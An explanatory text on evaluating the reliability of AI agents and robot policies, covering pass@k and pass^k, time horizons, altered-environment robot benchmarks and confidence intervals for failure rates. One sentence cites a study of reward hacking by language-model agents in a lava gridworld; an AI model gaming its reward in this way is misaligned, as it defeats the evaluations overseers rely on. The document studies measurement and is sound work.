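The weights can also change over time. OpenAI has measured how often its software agents complete research tasks for its staff. The Russian technology site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that the agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring model training, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run the models. If the agents did equal numbers of the two tasks, their overall success rate would be 52%. With four monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 68%, even though the agents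 had not improved at either. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they hand over as the models got better.

### Repeated attempts by AI agents

An AI agent of this kind is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in several steps. It may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail at the same task on the next. A single success rate therefore averages over attempts as well as tasks.

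Two measures with confusingly similar names separate these effects. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *Pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. For a task on which each independent attempt succeeds with probability q:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

pass^k = qᵏ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability q = 0.8, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds (pass@8) is above 99.9%, while the chance that all eight succeed (pass^8) is 17%. Pass@k suits work in which someone can check the attempts and keep a good one. Pass^k is the relevant figure for a customer-service agent that issues refunds, because every attempt counts.

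Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 80%. One succeeds with probability 0.8 on every task, so its pass^8 is 17%. The other always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails on the fifth, so its average pass^8 is 80%. Despite its higher pass^8, the second agent fails just as often as the first, but it is much easier to use safely as long as someone knows which tasks it fails on.

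Testers estimate pass^k from n attempts, c of them successful, by counting what fraction of all possible groups of k attempts contains only successes:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which takes the measure from a customer-service test called τ-bench, gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts. The estimate of pass^8 is then 1/45, or 2.2%, and *AgentWorld* presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten attempts are too few to support that claim. If q really is 0.8, the chance is 17%. The estimator is right on average, but with n = 10 it can return only 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, so the tester can learn very little from a single result.

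*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the corresponding estimator for pass@k and warns that the true success probability may be above zero even when the estimate is zero. Similarly, an agent that succeeds in all ten of its attempts has an estimated pass^k of 100% but may still fail on the eleventh.

Recent results include both scattered and concentrated failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each analytical task. On 48 tasks of one type, the model GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded at least once on 54% and every time on 31%. If all 48 tasks had been equally hard, 54% would imply a success probability of about 0.23 per attempt, and the model would have succeeded every time on only about 1% of them. So the tasks must differ greatly in difficulty, with the model nearly always succeeding on some and almost never on others. On 18 tasks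 of another type, the model failed all 54 attempts.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, released over 24 months, five times on each task of two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability rose only a little. They measured the consistency of outcomes by averaging (2q − 1)² over the tasks, where q is the share of the five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0.04 if it succeeds in two or three runs out of five. Consistency was low for all models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. The study covers only two benchmarks with one software set-up each, and one benchmark has just 26 usable tasks, so the slow progress in reliability may not be general.

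Rabanser and colleagues combine several such measures into an overall score but leave safety out. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would get a good safety score, and averaging that score with others would make the problem even harder to see.

The chosen success level matters just as much when the result is a length of time instead of a percentage. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also charts the 80% horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Models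 have advanced quickly since, but the figures still show how much a stricter requirement shortened the horizon, in this case by a factor of 5.5.

A formula fitted around 50% gives an unreliable estimate of a 99% horizon. For GPT-5, that estimate would be about half a minute, assuming the odds of success keep falling with task length at the rate these two figures imply. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for the models hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, then rises steadily for longer tasks. A ratio between two horizons is therefore hard to read as a ratio of difficulty.

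A benchmark is also a kind of nominal model. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks, because a program has to be able to mark them, and that real work is messier. He writes that the task horizon at 80% success in OpenAI's own research grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. His comparison is open to the same objection as any pooled figure, since the tasks OpenAI's staff handed over may have become harder in those months.

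### When the mean is the right criterion

Expected value is still a reasonable criterion in general. If a failure on route A really costs 100, and the team can replace the rover at that price, route A is the better choice and avoiding it wastes about 2.2 per mission on average. Over 1,000 missions, route A would fail about 50 times and route B about once, but route A would still have about a 93% chance of finishing ahead. Over 20 missions, it finishes ahead about 74% of the time, although it completes all 20 without a failure only 36% of the time.

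Utility theory offers a more general defence of using the mean. If someone's preferences between gambles satisfy a few consistency conditions, there is a way to assign numbers to outcomes so that the preferred gamble always has the highest mean. On this view, a strong dislike of failure should be reflected in the number assigned to failure, rather than by replacing the mean with another rule, as the risk-averse rover policies do. Knox and colleagues make a related point about cars. Rewarding fuel savings could in principle discourage a driver from accelerating out of danger, but if the designer has weighted fuel and collisions correctly, the effect on the number of collisions should be negligible.

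So the mean is the right criterion when each loss carries the right penalty, there are many runs, and losses can be recovered. The two-route example shows how much the last condition matters if the team has only one rover, so that the first failure ends the series of 20 missions. The expected number of successful missions is then 12.2 on route A and 19.8 on route B. Including the penalty of 100 for the failure, the expected total return is about 1,155 for route A and 1,740 for route B.

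This is still an expected-value calculation, and the safe route, B, is now better by a wide margin. The original calculation was wrong because it set the penalty for losing the rover at 100 and left out the later missions the rover would have completed. Before the first mission, those are worth about 1,650, far above the break-even penalty of 145. Route B is still better on the nineteenth mission, with only one more to come. Route A is better only on the twentieth, when no later missions depend on the rover.

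In safety-critical use, the first condition to fail is usually that the reward function gives outcomes the right values. A car's passengers, its manufacturer, pedestrians and the regulator would all value a collision differently, and Knox and colleagues found no established method for judging whether a reward function reflects the interests of such a group. The people who gain from a faster trip are often not the ones who get hurt, so a favourable average across everyone doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable.

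The number of runs varies more from case to case. A planetary rover makes one trip, so later trips cannot make up for a crash. A fleet of cars makes millions of trips, so its average costs are quite predictable, but no number of good trips compensates for a death. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful, because a person reviews the code before it runs and can discard the failures. The same failure rate may be unacceptable in an agent that acts without review.

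Raising the penalty for failure to a realistic level makes the mean return a reliable guide only if the failure probability is known well enough. Suppose a failure on route B returns −100,000 and a successful trip still returns 88. If the rover's failure probability is 0.1%, the mean return is about −12, and the team should cancel the mission. If it is 0.01%, the mean is about +78, and the mission should go ahead. A few hundred test runs are too few to distinguish the two probabilities.

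## Setting up the test: what counts as a failure and which environments to use

Before the first run, the tester has to decide which events count as failures and which environments to test the policy in. Either decision can change the failure rate from near 0% to near 100%, even if the policy stays the same.

### Collisions, limits and deadlines

A rover can fail by colliding with something, exceeding a limit such as a maximum tilt, arriving too late, or never arriving. A limit is often a proxy for actual damage. The aircraft example in *Policy Validation* counts a collision whenever the two aircraft are within 50 metres of each other as they pass, even if they do not touch. Stegmaier, Kurzer and Zöllner (2022), in *Cooperative Trajectory Planning in Uncertain Environments with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, simulated cars that merge, overtake and squeeze past each other. A car's trajectory counted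 as a success only if it was collision-free, physically drivable and inside the road boundaries.

A tester can count failures to arrive only after setting a time limit, or *horizon*. The horizon also affects the number of collisions. If a rover has a 0.1% chance of colliding at each step, it collides in 4.9% of 50-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs. If the horizon is too short, the test misses late collisions and counts slow but sound runs as timeouts. The right horizon usually depends on the mission, for example on the hours of daylight or the charge in the battery.

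The horizon should be set in seconds if the length of a step can change during the test. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action* policies, which are neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard set of 40 simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Among other alterations, Cui and colleagues changed the rate at which the controller runs. To keep one group of tasks at 11 seconds, they allowed 220 steps at the normal 20 steps per second, 55 at 5 per second and 1,100 at 100 per second.

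Some conditions have several parts or depend on the order of events. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such conditions that a program can check against each run. With G for "at every step" and F for "at some step", a successful rover run could be

G (no collision) and F (at the destination), both within 200 steps

and every other run is a failure. Belzner and Gabor (2017), in *Stacked Thompson Bandits*, used the condition that a ten-move plan causes at most two collisions. They estimated the probability that a plan meets it from 1,000 simulated runs.

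Writing the condition out also shows what it omits. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) define success for a robot arm as reaching the goal state at some step before the horizon. This is an F condition without a G condition, so an arm that knocks something over on the way can still count as a success.

### The policy that never moves

If only collisions count as failures, as in the rover tables from 2020 onwards, a rover that never moves has a failure rate of 0%. Belzner and Gabor's condition has the same flaw, since a robot can satisfy it by moving back and forth between two free cells. Cautious planning can produce such behaviour, as some policies computed with nested risk measures do not attempt the task.

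In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), an agent moves on a 5 by 5 grid with one cell of lava and one goal. A run ends when the agent reaches either one or after 50 steps. The paper reports the share of environments in which the agent reaches the goal separately from the share in which it enters the lava. An agent that stayed still would score 0% on both, so avoiding the lava this way would not count as success. The paper treats running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one.

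Testers should classify each run by whichever happens first, a collision, a timeout or a success, and report three counts that add up to the number of runs. "93 successes, 2 collisions and 5 timeouts" is more useful to a mission team than "7% failures", because a rover that has run out of time may still be able to send data.

Testers should also write down the definition of failure before the runs. Someone who has already seen the results can easily find reasons not to count a light scrape, or extend the horizon until a favoured policy's slow runs reach the goal.

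### Failures per run, per kilometre and per hour

A rate per run suits a mission with a fixed start and destination. For a taxi fleet, whose trips vary in length, a rate per kilometre or per hour is easier to interpret. Converting between them requires the distance driven, including in failed runs.

The 2015 test by Chow and colleagues can serve as an example. Suppose the cells are one metre wide, successful runs took about 46 moves under the risk-neutral policy and 56 under the CVaR policy, and collisions came after 20 moves. Then the rates are:

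risk-neutral: 121 failures / (279 × 46 m + 121 × 20 m) = 121 / 15.3 km = 7.9 per km

CVaR: 5 failures / (395 × 56 m + 5 × 20 m) = 5 / 22.2 km = 0.23 per km

At a driving speed of 100 metres per hour, the risk-neutral policy failed 0.79 times per hour and the CVaR policy 0.023 times. The risk-neutral policy failed 24 times as often per run but 35 times as often per kilometre, because its failed runs were short and the CVaR policy took longer routes.

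To go back from a rate λ per kilometre to a probability for a trip of d kilometres, use

p = 1 − exp(−λd)

For the risk-neutral policy, 1 − exp(−7.9 × 0.046) is about 30%, which agrees with the original count. The formula assumes that the danger is the same everywhere along the route. If nearly all the collisions happen at one narrow gap, doubling the length of the trip adds almost nothing to the risk.

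A rover can also lower either rate without planning better. Driving laps on open ground reduces its failures per kilometre, and standing still reduces its failures per hour.

### Severity and near misses

A single failure rate gives the same weight to a scratched wheel and a lost rover. Testers can instead sort failures into classes by consequence, for example damage that the rover survives, immobilisation and total loss, and report a rate for each. This avoids assigning a numerical value to every outcome, although someone still has to decide how high each rate may be.

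Measuring near misses makes use of the runs that did not fail. *Policy Validation* shows the distribution of the distance at which two aircraft passed each other in 10,000 simulated encounters. Only three of the encounters simulated under the optimised policy ended in a collision, too few to estimate the collision rate precisely, but every encounter contributes a distance. If aircraft often pass 60 metres apart under one policy and rarely pass within 200 metres under another, the distances will show the difference in far fewer runs than the collision counts would.

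Near misses are a good guide to failures only if the two arise in the same way. On the rover's map they do, because a route that passes next to a rock on the nominal map is the kind that a shifted rock will block. But a policy that brakes hard and always stops one metre short of a wall would have many near misses and possibly no collisions.

### Which alterations to make, and how large

Each kind of alteration represents a particular doubt about the real world, and data about that doubt should determine its size.

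**Shifted obstacles** represent errors in the map. A team can measure these errors by surveying part of the ground and comparing the true positions of the rocks with the mapped ones. Suppose the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 cells in each direction, and each rock is mapped at the centre of a cell. The rock then lies outside its cell in one direction with probability 0.096, and in at least one of the two directions with probability

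1 − (1 − 0.096)² = 0.18

The same calculation in reverse gives the map error implied by the published rover tests. A shift probability of 0.2 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.31 cells, and the probability of 0.5 used by Chow and colleagues corresponds to about 0.48 cells. Neither error is far-fetched for a map drawn from orbit, but whether it is realistic depends on the cell size in metres.

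**Added obstacles** represent objects that the map missed or that have arrived since it was made. If a survey of 2,000 cells finds six unmapped rocks, the density is 0.003 per cell. A straight route through 48 cells then has a 13% chance of crossing at least one unmapped rock (1 − 0.997⁴⁸ ≈ 0.13).

Some studies place obstacles less neutrally. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds them across the path that was optimal in training. In *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022), each tile turns to lava independently, with a probability that rises exponentially along the best path to the goal. These placements test whether a policy can cope with a blocked path, but the resulting failure rate does not estimate how often a path will be blocked in use.

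**Changed action noise** represents wheel slip, weak motors and late commands. Its level can be estimated from logs of commanded and actual movements. If 16 of 200 logged moves did not go as commanded, the slip probability is about 8%, and a policy planned for 5% should be tested at 8% or higher. Belzner and Gabor instead drew the probability of a failed action uniformly between 0 and 1, which is reasonable when nothing is known about the robot. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) delayed the commands to a simulated arm by one, three or five steps; five steps is a quarter of a second at LIBERO's usual rate. Averaged over the three delays, the seven policies tested kept 48% of their normal success rate.

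**Sensor error** represents what the policy gets wrong about its surroundings. Stegmaier and colleagues added normally distributed noise to the observed positions, speeds, sizes and headings of cars. With this noise, more computation for planning helped little and in some scenarios made the results worse, probably because the planner fitted its plan more closely to a false reading. They assumed the errors were independent and averaged zero. But a real camera mounted slightly crooked shifts everything in the same direction, so the tester should measure the constant part of the error as well as its spread.

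Where the error enters the system also matters. Cui and colleagues added noise to the hand position that the arm reports to its policy. With 1 centimetre of noise, average success hardly changed (93.1% against 93.2%), and over five sizes of noise from 2 millimetres to 5 centimetres it averaged about 92%. Adding 2 centimetres of the same kind of noise to the controller's own estimate cut one policy's success from 96% to 47%. Chen and colleagues also describe noise of up to 5 centimetres on the policy's input, but in their test no policy kept more than 51% of its normal success, including two that Cui and colleagues had tested. Chen and colleagues used larger noise in the hand's angle, up to 15 degrees instead of 8, which may or may not explain the disagreement.

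**Changed dynamics** represent a machine or a surface that behaves differently from the model. Weighing the load, measuring friction or reading the manufacturer's tolerances gives a range to test. Chen and colleagues multiplied the mass and friction of objects by factors between 0.8 and 1.25 in the mildest setting and between 0.5 and 2 in the strongest. They drew the factors on a logarithmic scale, so halving was as likely as doubling.

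Published tests still rarely use measured amounts of drift. Cui and colleagues, for example, write that even their two mildest levels are not meant to represent measured drift in real robots.

### Obstacles that are wrong together

The rover tests moved each obstacle independently, but real map errors often have a common cause, such as a misaligned satellite image that displaces every rock in the same direction. Floods and rockfalls also block neighbouring places at the same time.

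Zhou and Ceyhan (2025), in *Stochastic Path Planning in Correlated Obstacle Fields*, give one way to model this. Their map shows disk-shaped obstacles that may be real or false alarms. If obstacle i is real with probability ρᵢ, its log-odds are yᵢ = log(ρᵢ/(1 − ρᵢ)). The log-odds of all the obstacles follow a joint normal distribution, in which the covariance of two obstacles at distance d is

k(d) = σ² · exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

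Here σ sets how much the log-odds vary, and ℓ sets the distance over which they are correlated. The correlation is 0.61 at distance ℓ and 0.01 at three times that distance. To generate a test map, the program draws all the log-odds jointly, converts them to probabilities and then tosses one weighted coin per obstacle. If σ is small, every probability stays near one half and the coin tosses are almost independent, however large ℓ is.

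Correlation can raise or lower the failure rate. The earlier route passes three rocks at a distance of one cell. If all three are on the same side and each shifts independently with probability 0.5 in one of four directions, the route is blocked in 33% of maps. If they instead always shift together, it is blocked in only 12.5%, although the average number of rocks on the route is the same.

The effect is reversed for a rover that can see a blockage and take another route. If each of two possible routes is blocked in 10% of maps, both are blocked in 1% of maps when the blockages are independent, but in 10% when they are perfectly correlated. A test with independent obstacles can therefore overstate the failure rate of a fixed route past many rocks and understate that of a policy that relies on detours.

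Zhou and Ceyhan also prove that a planner that uses the correlation between obstacles does at least as well on average as one that ignores it. This advantage would not appear in a test with independent obstacles.

### A frozen policy, and what it can see

The policy stays frozen during the test because otherwise the test would measure something other than the planned policy's failure rate. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment on a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles, where the agents keep learning after the environment changes at episode 250. That measures how well a learner recovers, but a rover that breaks on its first collision has no chance to recover. If the real rover will replan from its own cameras, the tester should freeze the whole replanning program and let it compute new routes during the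 run, as it will in use.

The test environments must also be ones the policy has not trained on. An early test of this kind for learned policies is the lava world in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017). The agent learns to cross a lake of lava by a bridge, and in the test the bridge is one cell higher or lower. The agent trains on only one version of the map, because training on many would make the test map too similar to those it had already seen. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits the task with agents based on language models.

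A report should list what the policy observes, because failure rates are not comparable between agents that can see hazards and agents that cannot. In the lava world, an agent that sees the lava can steer around it, while one that follows a fixed path can only choose a path that stays as far from the lava as the training map allows, as the cautious rover policies do. A rover that observes only its own cell cannot react to a new rock, so its failure rate mostly measures how much clearance its routes leave. If the rover has a camera, its failure rate also depends on how well it detects hazards and responds to them.

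A policy may ignore an obstacle or target that is in plain view. Zhou, Xu and colleagues moved the objects that robot arms were supposed to pick up. The cameras showed the new positions, but the arms reached for the old ones. They made the same grasping motion even when the object was gone.

### Scenes that no policy could solve

Random changes to a map sometimes make the task impossible. On the rover's map, a rock next to the goal shifts onto it with probability 0.125, and then no policy can reach it. Including such maps makes every policy look worse and shrinks the relative differences between policies. Suppose a policy fails on 12 of 100 maps, and four of those 12 have a blocked goal. Its raw failure rate is 12%, but its failure rate on the maps that some policy could solve is 8 out of 96, or 8.3%.

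On a grid, a standard path search takes a fraction of a second to find the maps with no route to the goal. The tester should count these maps separately instead of silently deleting them, because the real world may contain some too. The rover should stop on such a map, and a collision there still counts as a failure.

It is much harder to tell whether a scene is solvable for a robot arm. Cui and colleagues replayed human demonstrations with a correction that exactly cancelled the fault. In scenes with miscalibrated movements, the corrected replays succeeded about as often as replays in normal scenes, so solutions existed. They also checked whether the objects needed for the task were visible, and in 5% of the runs with altered cameras, at least one never appeared in the picture.

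Discarding scenes because a particular program failed on them is risky, since they may still be solvable. When Cui and colleagues moved the base of the arm, a scripted controller could not confirm that 14 of 40 directions were solvable, but the tested policies solved 13 of those 14. Stegmaier and colleagues left 3 of their 15 scenarios out of the evaluation because their earlier planner could not solve them within 8,000 search iterations. They report that those scenarios needed more computation, so the scenarios were hard but not impossible, and the published success rates apply only to the easier 12.

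### A curve instead of a single point

The size of an alteration is usually uncertain, so a test at only one size is incomplete. Running the test at several sizes gives a curve of failure rate against size, which shows the size at which the policy breaks down.

*Policy Validation* plots such a curve for the aircraft policy. The planner assumed that the aircraft can change its vertical speed by at most 1 m/s every second, and the test varied this limit up to 2 m/s². With a limit of 0.25 m/s², the policy performs badly in some situations because the aircraft takes longer to reach the commanded climb or descent. With 1.25 m/s², it is slightly safer than planned. An aircraft needs 5 seconds to reach a climb rate of 5 m/s under the planner's limit. The lower limit adds 15 seconds to this, while the higher one saves only 1 second. A test at only one other limit would have missed this asymmetry.

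For the rover with three rocks beside its route, the curve follows from a formula. With a shift probability s, the route is blocked in 1 − (1 − s/4)³ of the maps:

| Shift probability | Route blocked |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 33% |

This curve rises steadily, but others rise abruptly. Chen and colleagues blurred the camera images at three strengths. The policy OpenVLA-OFT kept 61% of its normal success under the mildest blur, 29% under the next and 2% under the strongest. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths. The two would have looked nearly equal in a test with only the mildest blur.

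A curve of success rate against difficulty is informative only if its horizontal axis is a physical quantity. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts its altered tasks into five difficulty levels by how often four policies succeeded on them. Success falls from level to level largely because the levels were defined this way, so the curve doesn't show how much camera movement or blur a policy can tolerate.

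### Altered tests of learned robot policies

Fei and colleagues tested ten vision-language-action policies on LIBERO with seven types of change. On the unaltered tasks, the policies succeeded in 91% of runs on average. The averages below give each policy equal weight.

| Type of change | What changed | Mean success | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 91% | 77–98% |
| Camera | distance up to doubled, moved 15–75° around the scene, or turned 2–10° | 28% | 0–66% |
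| Robot | starting angles of the joints | 31% | 4–50% |
| Image noise | blur and similar distortions | 51% | 12–79% |
| Layout | objects added, or the target moved | 61% | 32–77% |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 61% | 4–92% |
| Language | reworded instruction | 65% | 27–84% |
| Background | textures of the room or table | 68% | 15–93% |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but moving the camera 75 degrees around the table is a large change. The layout results are more informative. For five of the policies, adding unrelated objects did little harm, but moving the target object lowered success considerably. Like the frozen rover policy, these policies seem to have learned positions that were correct for one layout.

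Inattention to the instructions explains the relatively good result for language. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well when the instruction was blank, and its success rate fell almost to zero when the instruction named a different object. Errors in an input don't affect a policy that ignores it, so a low failure rate under an alteration does not always mean that the policy handles the alteration well. Removing the input altogether is an easy way to check.

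*LIBERO-PRO* reports even steeper drops, with the success rates of three policies falling from above 90% to zero in some of the altered tests. Zhou, Xu and colleagues also moved the target object by increasing distances. Success rates dropped sharply beyond 0.2 units for OpenVLA and π0, and beyond about 0.4 for the stronger π0.5.

Newer policies handle altered tasks better, but their success rates still drop considerably. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeded in 96.8% of runs on LIBERO and, without further training, 80.0% on the altered tasks of LIBERO-Plus. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), six policies averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under robot changes, about twice the averages of the ten policies from 2025. The policy with the best score on the unaltered tasks fell to 74%, while one that had ranked below several others kept 85%.

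Chen and colleagues measured 79 to 97% on unaltered tasks and 40 to 63% across 22 kinds of alteration. Two policies with nearly identical normal scores, CogACT (94%) and AVA-VLA (95%), ended up at 58% and 50%. Cui and colleagues, who altered only the robot's own hardware and set-up, give results for eight policies by the size of the alteration:

| Level of alteration | Mean success |
|---|---|
| None | 93% |
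| 1 (mildest) | 91% |
| 2 | 85% |
| 3 | 77% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 51% |

At the middle level, success ranged from 45% when the main camera had moved to 93% when only the reported hand position was noisy.

So far, training on altered scenes has mostly helped policies handle the kinds of alteration they were trained on. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs from altered scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% under camera changes, but only from 22% to 30% under robot changes. Cui and colleagues later found that a policy trained this way did better than the original when the main camera had moved, turned or changed its lens, but was within two percentage points of the original on everything else, including a shifted wrist camera.

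Most of these tests apply one alteration at a time, which is likely to be too optimistic about a robot with several faults. If two alterations did their damage independently, success with both would be

success with both = (success with A × success with B) / success with neither

A policy that succeeds in 97% of runs normally, 80% under alteration A and 60% under alteration B should succeed in 49% under both if the two effects are independent. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of alterations over 2,000 runs each and found that success with both was consistently lower than independence predicts. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026) applies six alterations singly and all at once, at three sizes.

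### The tester's choice of distribution

The main objection to all such tests is that the result depends on a distribution the tester chose. Someone who wants a low failure rate can shift the rocks less. The mix of alterations in a benchmark also affects the result, even when nobody intends it. Ten of the 22 alterations in Chen and colleagues' benchmark affect vision. The policy UniVLA kept 39.5% of its normal success under those ten and about 59% under the other twelve, or 50% overall. With two vision alterations instead of ten, the overall figure would have been 56%.

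Every failure probability depends on a distribution of environments, even a probability measured in real use. If a rover has crossed a plain safely a thousand times, those crossings measure its failure rate only on plains. Once testers publish the distribution, others can examine it, repeat the test and argue about whether the rocks move too little. Testers have less room for choice when they base the distribution on measured map errors and slip rates.

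Separate results for each type and size also allow readers to apply their own weights. If a mission team believes that the shift probability is 0.1 with a chance of 60%, 0.2 with 30% and 0.5 with 10%, the route in the table above is blocked with probability

0.6 × 7.3% + 0.3 × 14.3% + 0.1 × 33% = 12%

A single pooled rate would not allow this calculation. Chen and colleagues likewise note that their benchmark's overall score summarises one particular mixture, and that a user whose robots suffer mainly from slow communication should look at the results for delay.

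The choice of weights affects failure rates more than it affects comparisons between policies. If one policy fails less often than another at every size of an alteration, it has the lower failure rate under any weighting. If each policy fails less often than the other at some sizes, the ranking depends on the weights, and the tester should say so.

None of this helps with alterations that nobody thought to include, and intuition is a poor guide to which ones matter. Cui and colleagues wrote down in advance that changing the controller's rate would do little harm, but average success fell from 93% to 15% when the rate was 5 steps per second instead of 20.

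## How many runs are needed and what a count shows

Once the tester has fixed the definition of failure and the distribution of environments, a policy has a single failure probability p, which the runs estimate. Most of the published rover tests used 100 runs per policy. That is enough to distinguish a policy that fails in 20% of runs from one that fails in 2%, but not enough to show that a policy is safe or to rank two good ones.

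### The standard error and where it breaks

The failure indicator I is either 0 or 1, so I² = I, and its variance is

Var(I) = E[I²] − (E[I])² = p − p² = p(1 − p)

The failure rate is the mean of n such indicators. If the runs are independent, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the failure rate, its *standard error*, is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The tester doesn't know the true failure rate, p, so they use the observed rate to estimate the standard error. For 9 failures in 100 runs, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, here from 3.4% to 14.6%. If the tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals computed this way should contain p.

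Dividing the standard error by the failure rate p gives the relative error. When p is small, this is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n runs. Precision therefore depends on how many failures occur. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means roughly 2,000 runs at p = 5% and 333,000 runs at p = 0.03%.

The optimised aircraft policy in *Policy Validation* had 3 collisions in 10,000 encounters, a rate of 0.03%. The chapter gives a relative error of 0.578 and a 95% interval from −0.004% to 0.064%. The lower end is impossible because a probability can't be negative, and the upper end is too low, since an exact calculation puts it at 0.088%. If there are no failures, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only 0%, regardless of the number of runs.

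The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which is symmetric, but the distribution of a small count is skewed. The formula also treats the observed rate as p, so when a test happens to produce too few failures, the interval is too narrow.

### Intervals that work near zero

The *Wilson interval* avoids putting the observed rate f into the standard error. It contains every p for which f lies within z standard errors of p, with the standard error computed from p itself:

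|f − p| ≤ z · √( p(1 − p) / n )

Solving this quadratic inequality for p gives the two ends of the interval:

[ f + z²/2n ± z · √( f(1 − f)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The *exact interval* uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal distribution. If each run fails with probability p, the probability of exactly k failures in n runs is C(n, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. For an observed count of k failures, the upper end of the interval is the p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of 2.5%, and the lower end is the p at which k or more would have that probability.

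Exact intervals contain the true p in at least 95% of tests, whatever p is, and are often wider than necessary. Wilson intervals contain it in about 95% of tests on average, but in somewhat fewer for some values of p. The upper end of the exact interval is the cautious choice for a safety claim.

The table applies all three methods to the counts Ahmadi and colleagues published for the 2020 constrained rover experiment, assuming each run used a new map.

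| Failures in 100 runs | Policy and grid | Normal interval | Wilson | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | EVaR, 10 × 10 and 15 × 15 | 0 to 0% | 0 to 3.7% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 1 | CVaR, 10 × 10 | −1.0 to 3.0% | 0.2 to 5.4% | 0.03 to 5.4% |
| 2 | EVaR, 20 × 20 | −0.7 to 4.7% | 0.6 to 7.0% | 0.2 to 7.0% |
| 3 | CVaR, 15 × 15 | −0.3 to 6.3% | 1.0 to 8.5% | 0.6 to 8.5% |
| 5 | CVaR, 20 × 20 | 0.7 to 9.3% | 2.2 to 11.2% | 1.6 to 11.3% |
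| 9 | Expected cost, 10 × 10 | 3.4 to 14.6% | 4.8 to 16.2% | 4.2 to 16.4% |
| 18 | Expected cost, 15 × 15 | 10.5 to 25.5% | 11.7 to 26.7% | 11.0 to 26.9% |
| 21 | Expected cost, 20 × 20 | 13.0 to 29.0% | 14.2 to 30.0% | 13.5 to 30.3% |

The three methods give nearly the same results at 21 failures but very different ones at 0 and 1. A tester who only wants an upper limit can put the whole 5% of error on that side, which lowers the limit for 0 failures from 3.6% to 3.0%. The EVaR policy's published failure rate of 0% is therefore compatible with a true rate of one rover in 33.

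*Policy Validation* also mentions a Bayesian alternative, which treats p as uncertain and describes it by a beta distribution. If every value of p was equally plausible before the test, then after 3 collisions in 10,000 encounters there is a 95% probability that p lies between 0.011% and 0.088%. Unlike a confidence interval, this is a direct statement about p. The range depends on the starting assumption, especially when failures are few. Someone who began with good reason to think the policy safe would get a lower range from the same three collisions.

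### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a mission team will accept a policy only if its failure probability is below some limit p, and plans a test in which no run may fail. A policy that fails with probability exactly p gets through n runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep this at or below 5%, the team needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

The inequality reverses because ln(1 − p) is negative. A limit of 1% requires 299 runs, 0.1% requires 2,995 and 0.01% requires 29,956. Since ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p, a good rule of thumb is n = 3/p.

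This test protects the mission team from policies that exceed the limit, but it often rejects a designer's acceptable ones. A policy with a failure probability of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. A policy with a failure probability of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, still fails the test about one time in four. If the test allows one failure, it needs 473 runs for the same 95% confidence, but the 0.1% policy then passes 92% of the time.

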